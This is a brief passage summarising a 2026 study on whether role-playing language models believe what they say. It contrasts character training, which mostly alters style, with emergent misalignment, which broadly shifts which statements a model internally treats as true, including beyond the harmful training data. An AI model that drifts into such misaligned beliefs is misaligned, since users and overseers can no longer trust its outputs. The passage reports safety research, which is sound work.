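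*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment differs from playing a character. Training a model to speak as a particular character changed its style but barely changed which statements it internally represented as true. Emergent misalignment changed that representation broadly, including on subjects outside the harmful training data.
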